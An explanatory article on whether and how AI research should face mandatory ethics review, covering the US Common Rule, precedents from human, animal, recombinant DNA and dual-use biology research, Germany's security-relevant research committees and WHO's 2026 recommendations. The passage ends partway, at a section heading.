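# Mandatory ethics review for AI research: proposals, precedents and the organisations that require it

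## What ethics review is and why most AI research falls outside it

In an ethics review, people outside a research team examine what harm the project may do and how the team will limit it. Such reviews are routine in medicine and psychology. Universities and hospitals have standing ethics committees to conduct them, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. The system developed in response to scandals in which researchers had abused the people they studied, and its purpose is still to protect research subjects.

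Research on artificial intelligence (AI) fits this arrangement badly. A team that builds a face-recognition system may never meet a volunteer or open a medical file. Any harm from its work comes later and falls on people who took no part in the research, such as a man whom the police arrest because the software confused him with someone else. Ethics committees mostly do not deal with this kind of harm, called societal harm to distinguish it from harm to the people studied. Some researchers, funders and governments have therefore argued for mandatory review of AI research, which a team must complete before it can get funding, begin work, publish or release what it has made.

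### How an ethics committee works

McKee (2023) notes in *Human Participants in AI Research* that American rules have influenced research ethics around the world, and much of the argument about AI starts from them. The main one is the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects first published in 1991. It got its name because fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the text of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The agencies revised it in 2017, and researchers have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, reports in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that this version was still in force in April 2026.

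The revised rule, given in full in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, either personally or through a close relative. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee may consult a specialist, such as a computer scientist, but the specialist cannot vote.

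The researcher submits a proposal and, if people will take part, the consent form they will sign. Committee members then check that the plan meets the rule's requirements. Risks to subjects must be as low as sound research design allows, and reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought. The choice of subjects must be fair. Subjects must give informed consent, unless the committee waives it on grounds the rule allows, and the team must protect their privacy.

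To approve a project, a majority of the IRB's members must attend the meeting, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The IRB can approve the project, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. For some low-risk studies, the chair or one experienced member can approve the project or ask for changes alone, but only the full IRB can refuse it. University officials may block a project that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one it has not approved. The IRB can later suspend its approval if the team departs from the agreed plan or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

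Under the Common Rule, covered research may not begin until the institution has certified to the funding agency that an IRB approved it, and federal money may not pay for the work before then. If a team starts early, the agency can suspend or end the grant, and it can count the breach against the institution and the lead researcher when they next apply. The rule contains no fine or criminal penalty. It is enforced almost entirely through control over federal money, which matters a good deal for AI because so much of the research takes place in companies that don't need that money. A privately funded project comes under the rule only if a federal agency regulates that research and has applied the rule to it.

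### Who counts as a human subject

All these duties apply only when research involves a human subject. The US Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46.102) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then studies that information or those samples. The definition also covers a living individual about whom a researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" or identifiable samples.

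Whether research falls under ethics review depends mostly on how a few smaller terms are defined. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes that a researcher makes to a person's surroundings. Interaction means communication or contact. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if they provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or can readily find out, whose it is. Information must be both private and identifiable to count, so a signed public post is excluded because it isn't private, and a hospital record without names or other identifiers is usually excluded because it isn't identifiable.

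A further filter, in section 46.104, exempts several kinds of research that do involve human subjects. The exemption that matters most for AI concerns secondary research, which is the reuse of material that somebody collected for another purpose. It applies if the material meets any one of four criteria:

- The information or samples are publicly available.
- The researcher records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, does not contact the people and will not re-identify them.
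- The material is health information, and federal health-privacy rules already govern its use.
- A federal agency does the research, or has it done, with data that the government gathered for other purposes and holds under federal privacy laws.

Universities have interpreted these provisions in a way that excludes most AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, a paper on a review scheme at Stanford University, emphasised the word "about". They reported that IRBs such as Stanford's do not classify a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behaviour. British universities can reach the same result without the American definition. The University of Leeds' *AI use in research*, an undated guidance page, told researchers that they did not need ethical review "for just using or developing AI tools", although other aspects of a project might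 need it. The university was reviewing that policy and warned that some types of AI research might require full review in future.

Some AI research does study people directly. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to annotate every paper from meetings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected original data from human participants. Of those, about a quarter reported an independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), so only about 2% of all the papers both collected human data and mentioned a review of it. Some studies may have been reviewed without the paper mentioning it, and an automated count will contain errors. Still, the 9% is a fair indication of how little AI research involves human participants.

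### The bar on long-range effects

Even a project with human subjects gets no review of its societal harm. Under section 46.111(a)(2), an IRB weighing a project's risks and benefits should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

The instruction is lopsided because the committee counts the importance of the knowledge a study is likely to produce as a benefit, but does not count what people may do with that knowledge as a risk. The rule does take some account of bystanders, since institutions must report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others", but that duty arises only after something has gone wrong.

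Stanford bioethicist David Magnus gave an example of the result in an interview in the university's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robotic devices had dealt very well with the risks to its research participants but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory. Under the Common Rule, an IRB would have had no grounds to object.

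A university can still examine societal harm through another body. The restriction applies to IRBs, and the rule expressly allows an institution to review approved research further and reject it.

### A project that escapes review

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that infers how stressed a person is from a video clip. A second version will identify the person by their walk. The team downloads several hundred thousand clips that people have posted on open websites to use as training data. The project is assessed under the rule as follows.

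1. Federal support. The team has a grant from a federal agency, so the Common Rule can apply. With a company's money the project would probably have dropped out here.
2. Research. The team is conducting a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it plans to publish. The project counts as research.
3. Intervention or interaction. The team films nobody and speaks to nobody. Nothing here makes the people in the clips human subjects.
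4. Identifiable private information. Many of the faces are recognisable, so the clips are identifiable. They are not private, because the people in them put them where anyone could watch. The project therefore has no human subjects, and it leaves the system.

A careful committee might hesitate at the last step, because posting a cooking video does not publish the poster's stress level or the name of a passer-by in the background. The definition covers a researcher who "generates" identifiable private information, and one could argue that the model does this. The team would then rely on the exemption for publicly available material. Meeting one of the exemption's criteria is enough, and the promise not to re-identify anybody belongs to a different criterion from public availability, so even a team whose purpose is identification need not make that promise. It is unclear from the text whether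 the exemption covers the model's inferences from the clips as well as the clips themselves.

Several changes to the plan would bring the project back within the scope of ethics review. If the team wrote to the people in the clips to ask how stressed they had felt, it would be interacting with them. If it used recordings of therapy sessions with the patients' names attached, it would hold identifiable private information, though removing everything that identifies the patients could put the project outside the scope again.

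The clearest case is recruiting volunteers and filming them while they do timed mental arithmetic. Under section 46.119, a project that began without human subjects needs IRB approval before adding them, and then the funding agency's approval of the change. This work may also be exempt, however. The rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance, provided that the tasks are brief, harmless and painless. Its examples include solving puzzles under various noise conditions. Because the videos would show faces, the team would have to show that a leak could not damage the volunteers' job prospects or reputation, or undergo a limited IRB review of its privacy measures. Using a heart-rate monitor would probably rule out the exemption, which covers only spoken or written responses and audiovisual recording.

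Paying online workers to label the clips is harder to classify, because the team communicates with the workers but is not studying them. McKee describes an unsettled debate in which the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society, treats annotators as distinct from human subjects, while other scholars regard labelling as participation that brings ethical duties.

Suppose the project does go to a full committee because it involves volunteers. The members will ask whether the arithmetic is too distressing and who can see the footage. Critics of such research worry that an employer might later use the stress model to monitor staff, or that a police force might use the walking model to identify people at a demonstration. These uses are long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

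### Possible changes to the rule

The current rule could come to cover somewhat more research. Agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and must list technologies capable of producing identifiable private information. The Congressional Research Service reports concern that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous data, and questions whether the rule adequately protects people when developers use private identifiable information to build AI applications. Either concern could lead to more review of data. An agency head may also extend some or all of the rule's requirements to classes of research that it does not otherwise cover, so long as the agency conducts, supports or regulates them. In principle, an agency could already send all the AI projects it funds to IRBs, but the IRBs would apply criteria written for human subjects, including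 the bar on considering long-range effects.

HHS, by contrast, plans to ease oversight of human research. According to a Hebrew article by Blizovsky (2026), an entry in the department's regulatory agenda proposes widening the exemptions for some low-risk studies and relaxing the handling of negligible changes to approved plans. HHS acknowledges in the entry that some studies would get less oversight. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a highly critical newsletter article, quotes the department as expecting "a more risk-based application" of the requirements. By early October 2026 HHS had published no wording for the new exemptions, so it is too early to tell which studies would become exempt.

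### Timing, authority and power

Schemes for reviewing AI research differ in when the review happens, who requires it and what the reviewers can do.

Ethics review can happen before funding, before work begins, before publication or before release. In an early review, the team can still change its plan, but the plan may be vague and the results are unknown. Reviewers at the publication stage can see the results, but the team has already built the system. Bernstein and colleagues favour early review, arguing that researchers should think about ethics before they have fixed their data, models and evaluation methods. Review before release usually concerns a finished model. Many companies' safety reviews happen at this stage and check the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, which is a narrower task than reviewing the ethics of a research project.

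A funder, an employer, a publisher or the state may require ethics review, and who can avoid it depends largely on which of them requires it. Funders can require it of researchers who want their money, and conferences and journals can require it of those who want to publish with them. Employers can require it of their own staff, as Microsoft Research has done since 2013 with a programme that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Only the state can require it of a company that needs no grant and does not care to publish. The state wrote the Common Rule but enforces it largely as a funder.

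Some ethics reviewers can only give advice, while others can set conditions or, like an IRB, refuse a project outright. This power is separate from whether the review is compulsory. Stanford, for example, requires applicants for certain AI grants to go through the university's review, but the funding programme makes the final decision.

In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that others had called for regulated ethics review of AI research but that "few organizations require this currently". The biggest change since then has been in China, where the state now requires such review.

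## How other fields came to require review before research

Scientists in several fields already need approval before starting a project, and people who want mandatory review of AI research often borrow from those systems. Of the five main precedents, four are American and cover research on people, altered DNA, animals and dangerous germs. The fifth is German and covers every discipline.

### Human research

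In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 without it in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe how the disease progresses untreated. Staff told the men that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it. In 1969 the government asked a panel of doctors whether to end the study, and they recommended continuing it. The study ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it.

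Since 1966 the Public Health Service had already refused to fund research on people unless a committee at the applicant's institution had reviewed it. That policy was written for outside grant-holders, however, and Tuskegee was the Service's own study. Congress put the practice into law with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any institution applying for Public Health Service money for human research to have an institutional review board (IRB).

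The Act also created a national commission to work out principles for such research. Its Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three. Respect for persons is the basis of informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. The Tuskegee study had not done this when it recruited poor Black farmers. The commission recognised that research can carry risks for society as well as for subjects. Even so, the government's 1981 regulations introduced the bar on considering long-range effects that is now in the Common Rule.

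By 1974, ethics review was already a condition of federal research funding. Nearly every American research university wanted the grants and so set up a review board. A university that neglects its review duties can lose far more than one grant. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Medical products are the main exception to this reliance on funding, because the Food and Drug Administration requires IRB review of trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them.

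### Recombinant DNA

Scientists working on recombinant DNA raised safety concerns themselves, before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg held off. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until the risks were better understood.

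About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments should not be done at all. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into its Guidelines in 1976.

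The Guidelines require an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people. Two of them must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. Riskier experiments need more review. Many routine experiments are exempt, some require researchers to notify the committee when they begin, and riskier ones need the committee's approval first. A few, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, also need approval from NIH. The committee can refuse an experiment or insist on stricter containment. NIH can cut off funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA work at the same institution.

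Private companies could ignore the Guidelines unless another authority adopted them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in 1977, making them binding on everyone who did such work in the city. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 as experience accumulated and the feared harms did not appear.

These rules apply to a technique, so they don't cover a laboratory that grows a natural pathogen without altering its genes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy covering all laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. The policy would apply to privately funded work too, if the institution receives any NIH money. It would let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk classes of experiment on behalf of the whole committee, which the current Guidelines forbid (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to post all their incident reports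 on a public website. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the draft as under consideration on 24 November.

### Animal research

In 1981 an activist working undercover in a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, photographed injured monkeys in filthy cages, and the police raided the building. Three years later, intruders at a University of Pennsylvania head-injury laboratory took videotapes that showed staff joking about brain-damaged baboons. In 1985 Congress passed two laws requiring animal care committees. The Health Research Extension Act covered institutions funded by the Public Health Service. An amendment to the Animal Welfare Act covered a wider range of research facilities, including many private ones, and made the Department of Agriculture responsible for enforcement.

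The funding rules cover every live vertebrate, but the Animal Welfare Act covers only certain warm-blooded species and excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up most laboratory mammals. A company that experiments on such mice with its own money may therefore face no federal review requirement, much as an AI company falls outside the Common Rule. Harvard Medical School notes that in September 2026 NIH asked institutions whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use, by species and level of pain. The figures would be public and include mice, rats, fish and frogs.

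Every committee must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Researchers have to explain why they need animals, how many they will use, how they will limit pain and whether they looked for alternatives to painful procedures. The committee can demand changes, refuse the project or suspend it later, and the institution cannot overrule a refusal. An institution that breaches the rules can lose its federal funding. Under the Animal Welfare Act the Department of Agriculture can also seek fines, so laboratories that take no public money face some enforcement too. The committees do not review whether the results might harm people.

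### Dual-use biology

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that someone could also use to do harm. Two experiments that became known in 2011 most influenced the American rules on it. Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus might start a pandemic. Critics replied that the altered virus could start one if it escaped, and that the published method could help someone start one deliberately.

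A 2012 US government policy required funding agencies to check their projects against two lists, one of 15 pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. A project needed special review if it combined an item from each. In 2014, a second policy required universities and other institutions to check theirs against the same lists. That year the government also paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. In 2017, it replaced the pause with review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services.

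That panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The magazine also reported that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed those experiments afterwards. Whether the Wuhan work met the official definition is disputed. Either way, the panel could review only what a funding agency sent it.

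In May 2024 the government published a single policy to replace the earlier ones. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

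In that replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. This is work with a biological agent that aims at one of the following outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of doing so, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences":

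- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or more easily spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The old list of pathogens no longer applies, so research on any microbe or biological toxin may be covered. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, research of this kind. If so, the researcher and an institutional review body, which has at least five members with relevant expertise, prepare an analysis of the project's risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, a new national body reviews a fuller assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes, then makes a recommendation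 to the agency, normally within 90 days.

Researchers whose work unexpectedly enters the banned area must stop and report it within 24 hours. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern, which partly addresses the weakness of the 2017 panel. Violators can lose their current grants and be ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

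The requirement is again tied to funding. An institution that receives federal life-sciences funding must check all its work in the field, including projects funded by others, and report the risky ones each year. Institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The policy acknowledges that stopping this research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation.

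By late November 2026 the new system was not yet fully working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, gave agencies 90 days to set up the national body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. A week after the second deadline, Harvard Medical School listed no such guidance from NIH, and projects flagged as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

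The pause affects work that few people would consider pandemic research. Science and Technology Review, a Chinese magazine, reported in September 2026 that the pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky experiments, said in the magazine that the wording was so unclear that the pause could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expected a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

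### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

The bird flu experiments also caused alarm in Germany. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law on dual-use biology. The country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, chose self-regulation instead. That year they jointly asked universities and institutes to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German initials). They argue that law can control research only to a limited extent, because methods keep changing and nobody can reliably predict how people will apply the results.

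The German definition is much broader than the American one. The *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, DFG and Leopoldina's guide for the committees, defines research as security-relevant if someone could misuse its results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage would be considerable. Nearly all disciplines can produce such work. Social scientists, for example, might make disinformation campaigns more efficient, and lawyers might construct justifications for human rights abuses.

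AI is within the committees' scope. In the talk *Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, Fritsch (2021), head of the office that supports the scheme, gave the example of AI that finds and repairs software flaws but that criminal hackers could use to find flaws to exploit.

A researcher with a worrying project asks the committee for advice. Its members consider how likely misuse is, how much damage it could do, whether similar information is already public, and what society would lose if nobody did the research. They may suggest a different method, a change of partners, or delayed or partial publication. DFG and Leopoldina decline to set general "red lines" and leave final responsibility with the lead scientist, so a committee can advise against a project but cannot forbid it.

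Some outside pressure still exists. In their 2024 progress report on the scheme, the DFG and the Leopoldina note that four German states mention research ethics committees in their higher education laws. The federal research ministry required applicants in some programmes, including international projects on quantum technology, to consult their institution's committee, if it had one, when they saw a risk of serious misuse. The DFG asks applicants who see such a risk to describe it and to attach the committee's opinion if their university's rules require its involvement. Review is close to mandatory for these applicants, though it depends on their own judgement that a risk exists.

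By September 2024 the scheme had at least 122 committees or similar bodies, advising more than 300 institutions, and DFG and Leopoldina still put the number at more than 120 at the end of 2025. But the committees handle very few cases. The organisers surveyed their contacts at German institutions about cases in 2022 and 2023, and about half replied, from institutions with 59 of the committees. Only 11 committees reported giving advice, on at least 30 projects. Seven of the projects were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, and the field of the other 15 was not given.

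If the remaining committees reviewed projects at about the same rate, the national total would be around 60 in two years, or roughly one per committee every four years. The organisers believe the true number is well above the 30 they could document, but even several times that figure would be a tiny share of German research.

The committees that did receive cases cleared at least seven projects without conditions, cleared 11 with conditions and advised against two entirely. One condition was that researchers bring risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens back to the committee before publishing them. In another case, a committee partly discouraged work on simulation software because the partners included a company with close military ties.

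It is hard to tell whether the numbers are low because few projects are dangerous or because few are referred. The survey somewhat supports the second explanation. On average, the contacts put their committee's visibility within their own institution at less than 50 percent, and a quarter put it below 30 percent.

### The five systems compared

| Field and the events behind its rules | What triggers review | Who reviews | Harm considered | What reviewers can refuse | Sanction |
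|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human research (Tuskegee, exposed in 1972) | A human subject | IRB | Harm to subjects | The project | Loss of federal money |
| Recombinant DNA (early gene splicing; Asilomar, 1975) | Use of a technique | Biosafety committee; also NIH for a few experiments | Harm to staff, neighbours and the environment, mainly from escape | The experiment or its level of containment | Loss of NIH money |
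| Animal research (exposés of 1981 and 1984) | A live animal of a covered species | Animal care committee | Suffering of the animals | The project | Loss of federal money; fines under the Animal Welfare Act |
| US dual-use biology (bird flu experiments, 2011; current policy, 2026) | Seven outcomes, combined with possible serious harm to society | Researcher and institution, then a national body | Harm to society from accident or misuse | The national body can recommend against funding; the most dangerous work is banned from it | Loss of federal money, for up to five years |
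| German security-relevant research (bird flu experiments, 2011) | Usually the researcher's own concern about misuse | Local ethics committee | Harm to people, society or the environment from misuse | Usually nothing; it advises and recommends conditions | None of its own, though a funder may ask for its opinion |

### How well the precedents fit AI

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, distinguish "narrow" impacts, which come from the research process itself, from "broad" ones, which include the effects of later applications. They class IRB review as narrow. Animal care committees belong in the same group. Biosafety committees include members of the public because they consider outsiders, but they focus mostly on what might escape from the laboratory. Only the dual-use rules and the German committees deal directly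 with what other people might do with the results.

Even these two only partly fit AI. They were designed for accidents and misuse, whereas much of the harm that worries critics of AI research comes from ordinary use. A police force that arrests the wrong man using face-recognition software is still using the software for its intended purpose. The German definition comes closest to covering such a case, because it includes harm to freedom and human dignity, and a committee could reasonably treat oppressive surveillance as misuse. The American dual-use policy would not apply, because face-recognition research involves no biological agent.

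The precedents also differ in how easily a researcher can tell that a project needs review. A scientist knows whether an experiment uses live monkeys or spliced DNA. The American dual-use lists of 2012 and 2014 were nearly as simple to apply, but they could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted germ. The US government has now replaced the list of germs with a judgement about risk, which critics have called vague. Germany never had a list, and its committees get few cases.

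An experiment with British grant applications suggests that researchers can find the open-ended approach hard. Prunkl and colleagues recount that nanoscientists applying to a public funder had to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical concerns their work might raise. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they complained that they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. An AI review that relied on researchers to volunteer their own concerns could easily have the same problem.

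AI has no close equivalent of a list of dangerous germs, because harmless and harmful projects use the same data, software and computer chips. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and regulators could use it to identify the largest models, but that would miss a small system for tracking people at demonstrations. Regulators could instead list purposes or abilities, as Chinese rules do for the kinds of AI work that need a second, government-organised review. Such a list can cover smaller systems, but many of the abilities are useful as well as dangerous. An entry for AI that finds software flaws, for example, would cover people who repair the flaws as well as people who exploit them.

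Containment does not carry over well to AI research either. A biosafety committee can often approve a risky experiment by requiring a more secure laboratory. An AI team can keep a model off the internet during testing, but once the team publishes the model, anyone can copy it and no committee can recall the copies.

None of the four American systems covered a well-known experiment described in a 2022 paper, because it involved no human volunteers, animals, gene splicing or altered pathogens. Researchers took AI software normally used to screen drug candidates for toxicity and used it to find poisons. Within hours it had identified thousands of highly toxic molecules, many of them previously unknown, although someone would still have had to make and test them before they could serve as weapons. Even the 2026 policy prohibits purely computational work only if it involves a country, institution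 or person on the government's list of concern, although its rules do apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous computer-designed biological agent.

The German approach could have dealt with the case. The DFG and the Leopoldina report that members of the committee that oversees the scheme later tried their assessment questions on the poison study in a simulated consultation. A real consultation would have depended on the researchers recognising the danger and asking for advice before they had seen what the software could do.

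## The case for giving AI research to ethics committees

One way to make review of AI research compulsory is to assign it to the committees that already review research on people. They have staff, procedures and, in many countries, legal authority to stop a project before it starts. Researchers complain about the paperwork but mostly accept the system. Prunkl and colleagues note that respondents to various surveys generally regarded institutional review boards as useful and necessary, and that ethics review is becoming more common in computer science. A new body would have to earn that acceptance. Supporters therefore want to widen the existing committees' remit to cover AI and give members the skills to judge it.

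### Widening the remit

An early proposal concerned the meaning of "human subject". While US agencies were revising the Common Rule, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) argued in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* that rules made for biomedical research fit data science badly. The rules treat public data as nearly harmless, but Metcalf and Crawford wrote that the risk also depends on what researchers do with the data. One of their examples was a 2016 study that used geographical data to identify the pseudonymous street artist Banksy.

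Another was Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014. Facebook altered some users' news feeds, for instance by showing fewer positive posts, to see whether those users expressed more sadness. The World Health Organization says in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) that Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, did not review it. Cornell reasoned that Facebook had already run the experiment and that the university's own researcher "was not directly engaged in human research".

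Metcalf and Crawford wanted ethicists to work out what protection is due to a "data subject", someone whose data researchers use without ever meeting them. Under their proposal, a team that downloaded public video clips to train a stress detector would have obligations to the people in them. US agencies did not adopt the idea, and the revised Common Rule still exempts research on publicly available information. The change would not have protected a man whom the police arrested because of a faulty face match, unless his picture was in the researchers' data.

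Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters made a narrower proposal in a 2018 letter to *Nature*, "AI surveillance studies need ethics review". Under such a rule, the purpose of the research would trigger review, whether or not it had human subjects. A project to recognise people by their walk would go to a committee even if all its data were public, but a general video-analysis tool that a police force later adapted probably would not. American committees would also need new criteria for approval, because they are barred from considering long-range effects.

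Sara Jordan proposed a review committee separate from existing ethics boards in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. A university could set up such a committee without waiting for the government to rewrite the Common Rule, and could choose members who understand AI. But no federal law would send projects to the new committee, so the university would have to make review compulsory itself, losing much of the advantage of using a system that already exists.

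### Reviewing a project more than once

The best-known British study of the question is *Looking before we leap* (2022), which the Ada Lovelace Institute produced with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The team reviewed the literature and held workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers who work on the ethics of AI and data science. Participants came from both universities and companies. These methods are good for identifying problems, but they cannot show how common those problems are.

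The team found that committees still concentrate on consent and participants' privacy, as they would in a medical study. In AI research, harmful uses may become clear only when a project is well under way. Times Higher Education reported that the study cited several controversial AI projects that committees had approved, including face-analysis software that supposedly detected homosexuality or criminality, and chatbots that could spread disinformation. Because committees reviewed these projects and still approved them, widening their remit may not be enough.

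The recommendations listed in UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a summary by the British public funder, include reviews at several stages of a project, evaluation of broader effects on society, and training for staff and researchers. Later reviews could take place when a team develops a product and when it puts it into use. Researchers might also have to write a statement of possible good and bad effects before submitting a paper. Universities would bring more disciplines into the reviews and pay staff for time spent on committees. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Times Higher Education that committees were struggling with the risks of AI, but could play an important role if they had the right resources, expertise, incentives and frameworks.

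### The World Health Organization's 2026 document

WHO published its document on 21 July 2026 and announced it on 21 September. The document covers only health research and leaves out drug discovery, which WHO treated separately in 2024. It deals with studies that use AI to analyse data, studies that use AI tools to do part of the research (such as finding participants), and studies that test AI products meant for patients or clinics.

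WHO gives six reasons why current oversight may be inadequate:

- The rules on what needs review are vague and miss several types of AI research.
- Existing guidance does not address all the concerns AI raises, and reviewers do not yet apply WHO's own principles for AI in health.
- Committees may be poorly suited to how, when and where AI research happens.
- Committees lack expertise, training and staff.
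- Researchers are not yet applying ethical standards when they design and run their studies.
- Funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to data are not managing the risks adequately.

Timing is a bigger problem in AI than in most medicine. A drug can take ten years to reach patients, whereas AI research can lead to a commercial product in as little as 12 months. Committees normally review a project before it starts, when perhaps nobody knows how biased the model will be or what else the team will do with the data. They are supposed to check again while the study is running, but often lack the resources.

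A company can run an experiment through social media in many countries at once without a partner institution in any of them, so it is unclear which committee should review the work. When several committees review the same project, they may give conflicting instructions.

Many companies never submit their health research to an independent committee. They may regard it as product development, and a committee might agree. WHO describes a sepsis predictor that an American supplier of electronic health records built from its own patient records and released quickly to hospitals. Independent researchers later found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company disputed the findings but eventually released a new version. WHO does not show that an ethics committee would have caught this inaccuracy, which a good clinical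 test could also have revealed.

### Studies that use only existing data

Suppose a team uses stored mammograms to train a model to spot breast cancer, then tests it on others that doctors have already diagnosed. The team meets no patients and may not have their names. Countries disagree about whether such a study needs review by an ethics committee. The United States and Switzerland do not require it for research on suitably anonymised or de-identified health data, but the Indian Council of Medical Research requires it for the use of health datasets and the secondary use of medical records.

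WHO wants some form of oversight for many of these studies, but not necessarily by an ethics committee, and it does not recommend the Indian approach for everyone. For health data that researchers have not anonymised, it suggests that governments amend data protection law to require committee review. For anonymised data, it suggests that oversight could come from a data access committee, which decides who may use a particular dataset, or from a new kind of specialist committee. Some uses of AI, such as a more sophisticated statistical analysis of an existing dataset, may need no ethics review.

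WHO also describes, but does not prescribe, a system for sorting projects by risk, similar to the one in the European Union's AI Act. Ethics committees would review research in the "high" and "unacceptable" categories. Lower-risk work might still get a quicker check, because a badly designed study can mislead other scientists even if it endangers nobody directly.

There are good reasons for ethics committees to review research that uses anonymised data. Someone may be able to identify the people in a dataset by combining it with other data, and removing names does little to anonymise a voice recording or a genome. The results can also harm groups. If a model links a genetic marker to a disease, an insurer could raise premiums for everyone with the marker, including people whose data the researchers never used, and consent from the original patients would not prevent this.

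WHO calls review by ethics committees indispensable and wants to strengthen them, but would have other bodies share the work and sometimes replace them. Its expert group concluded that expanding the committees' mandate could overwhelm them, since AI lets researchers carry out many more studies much faster.

### What WHO asks of each party

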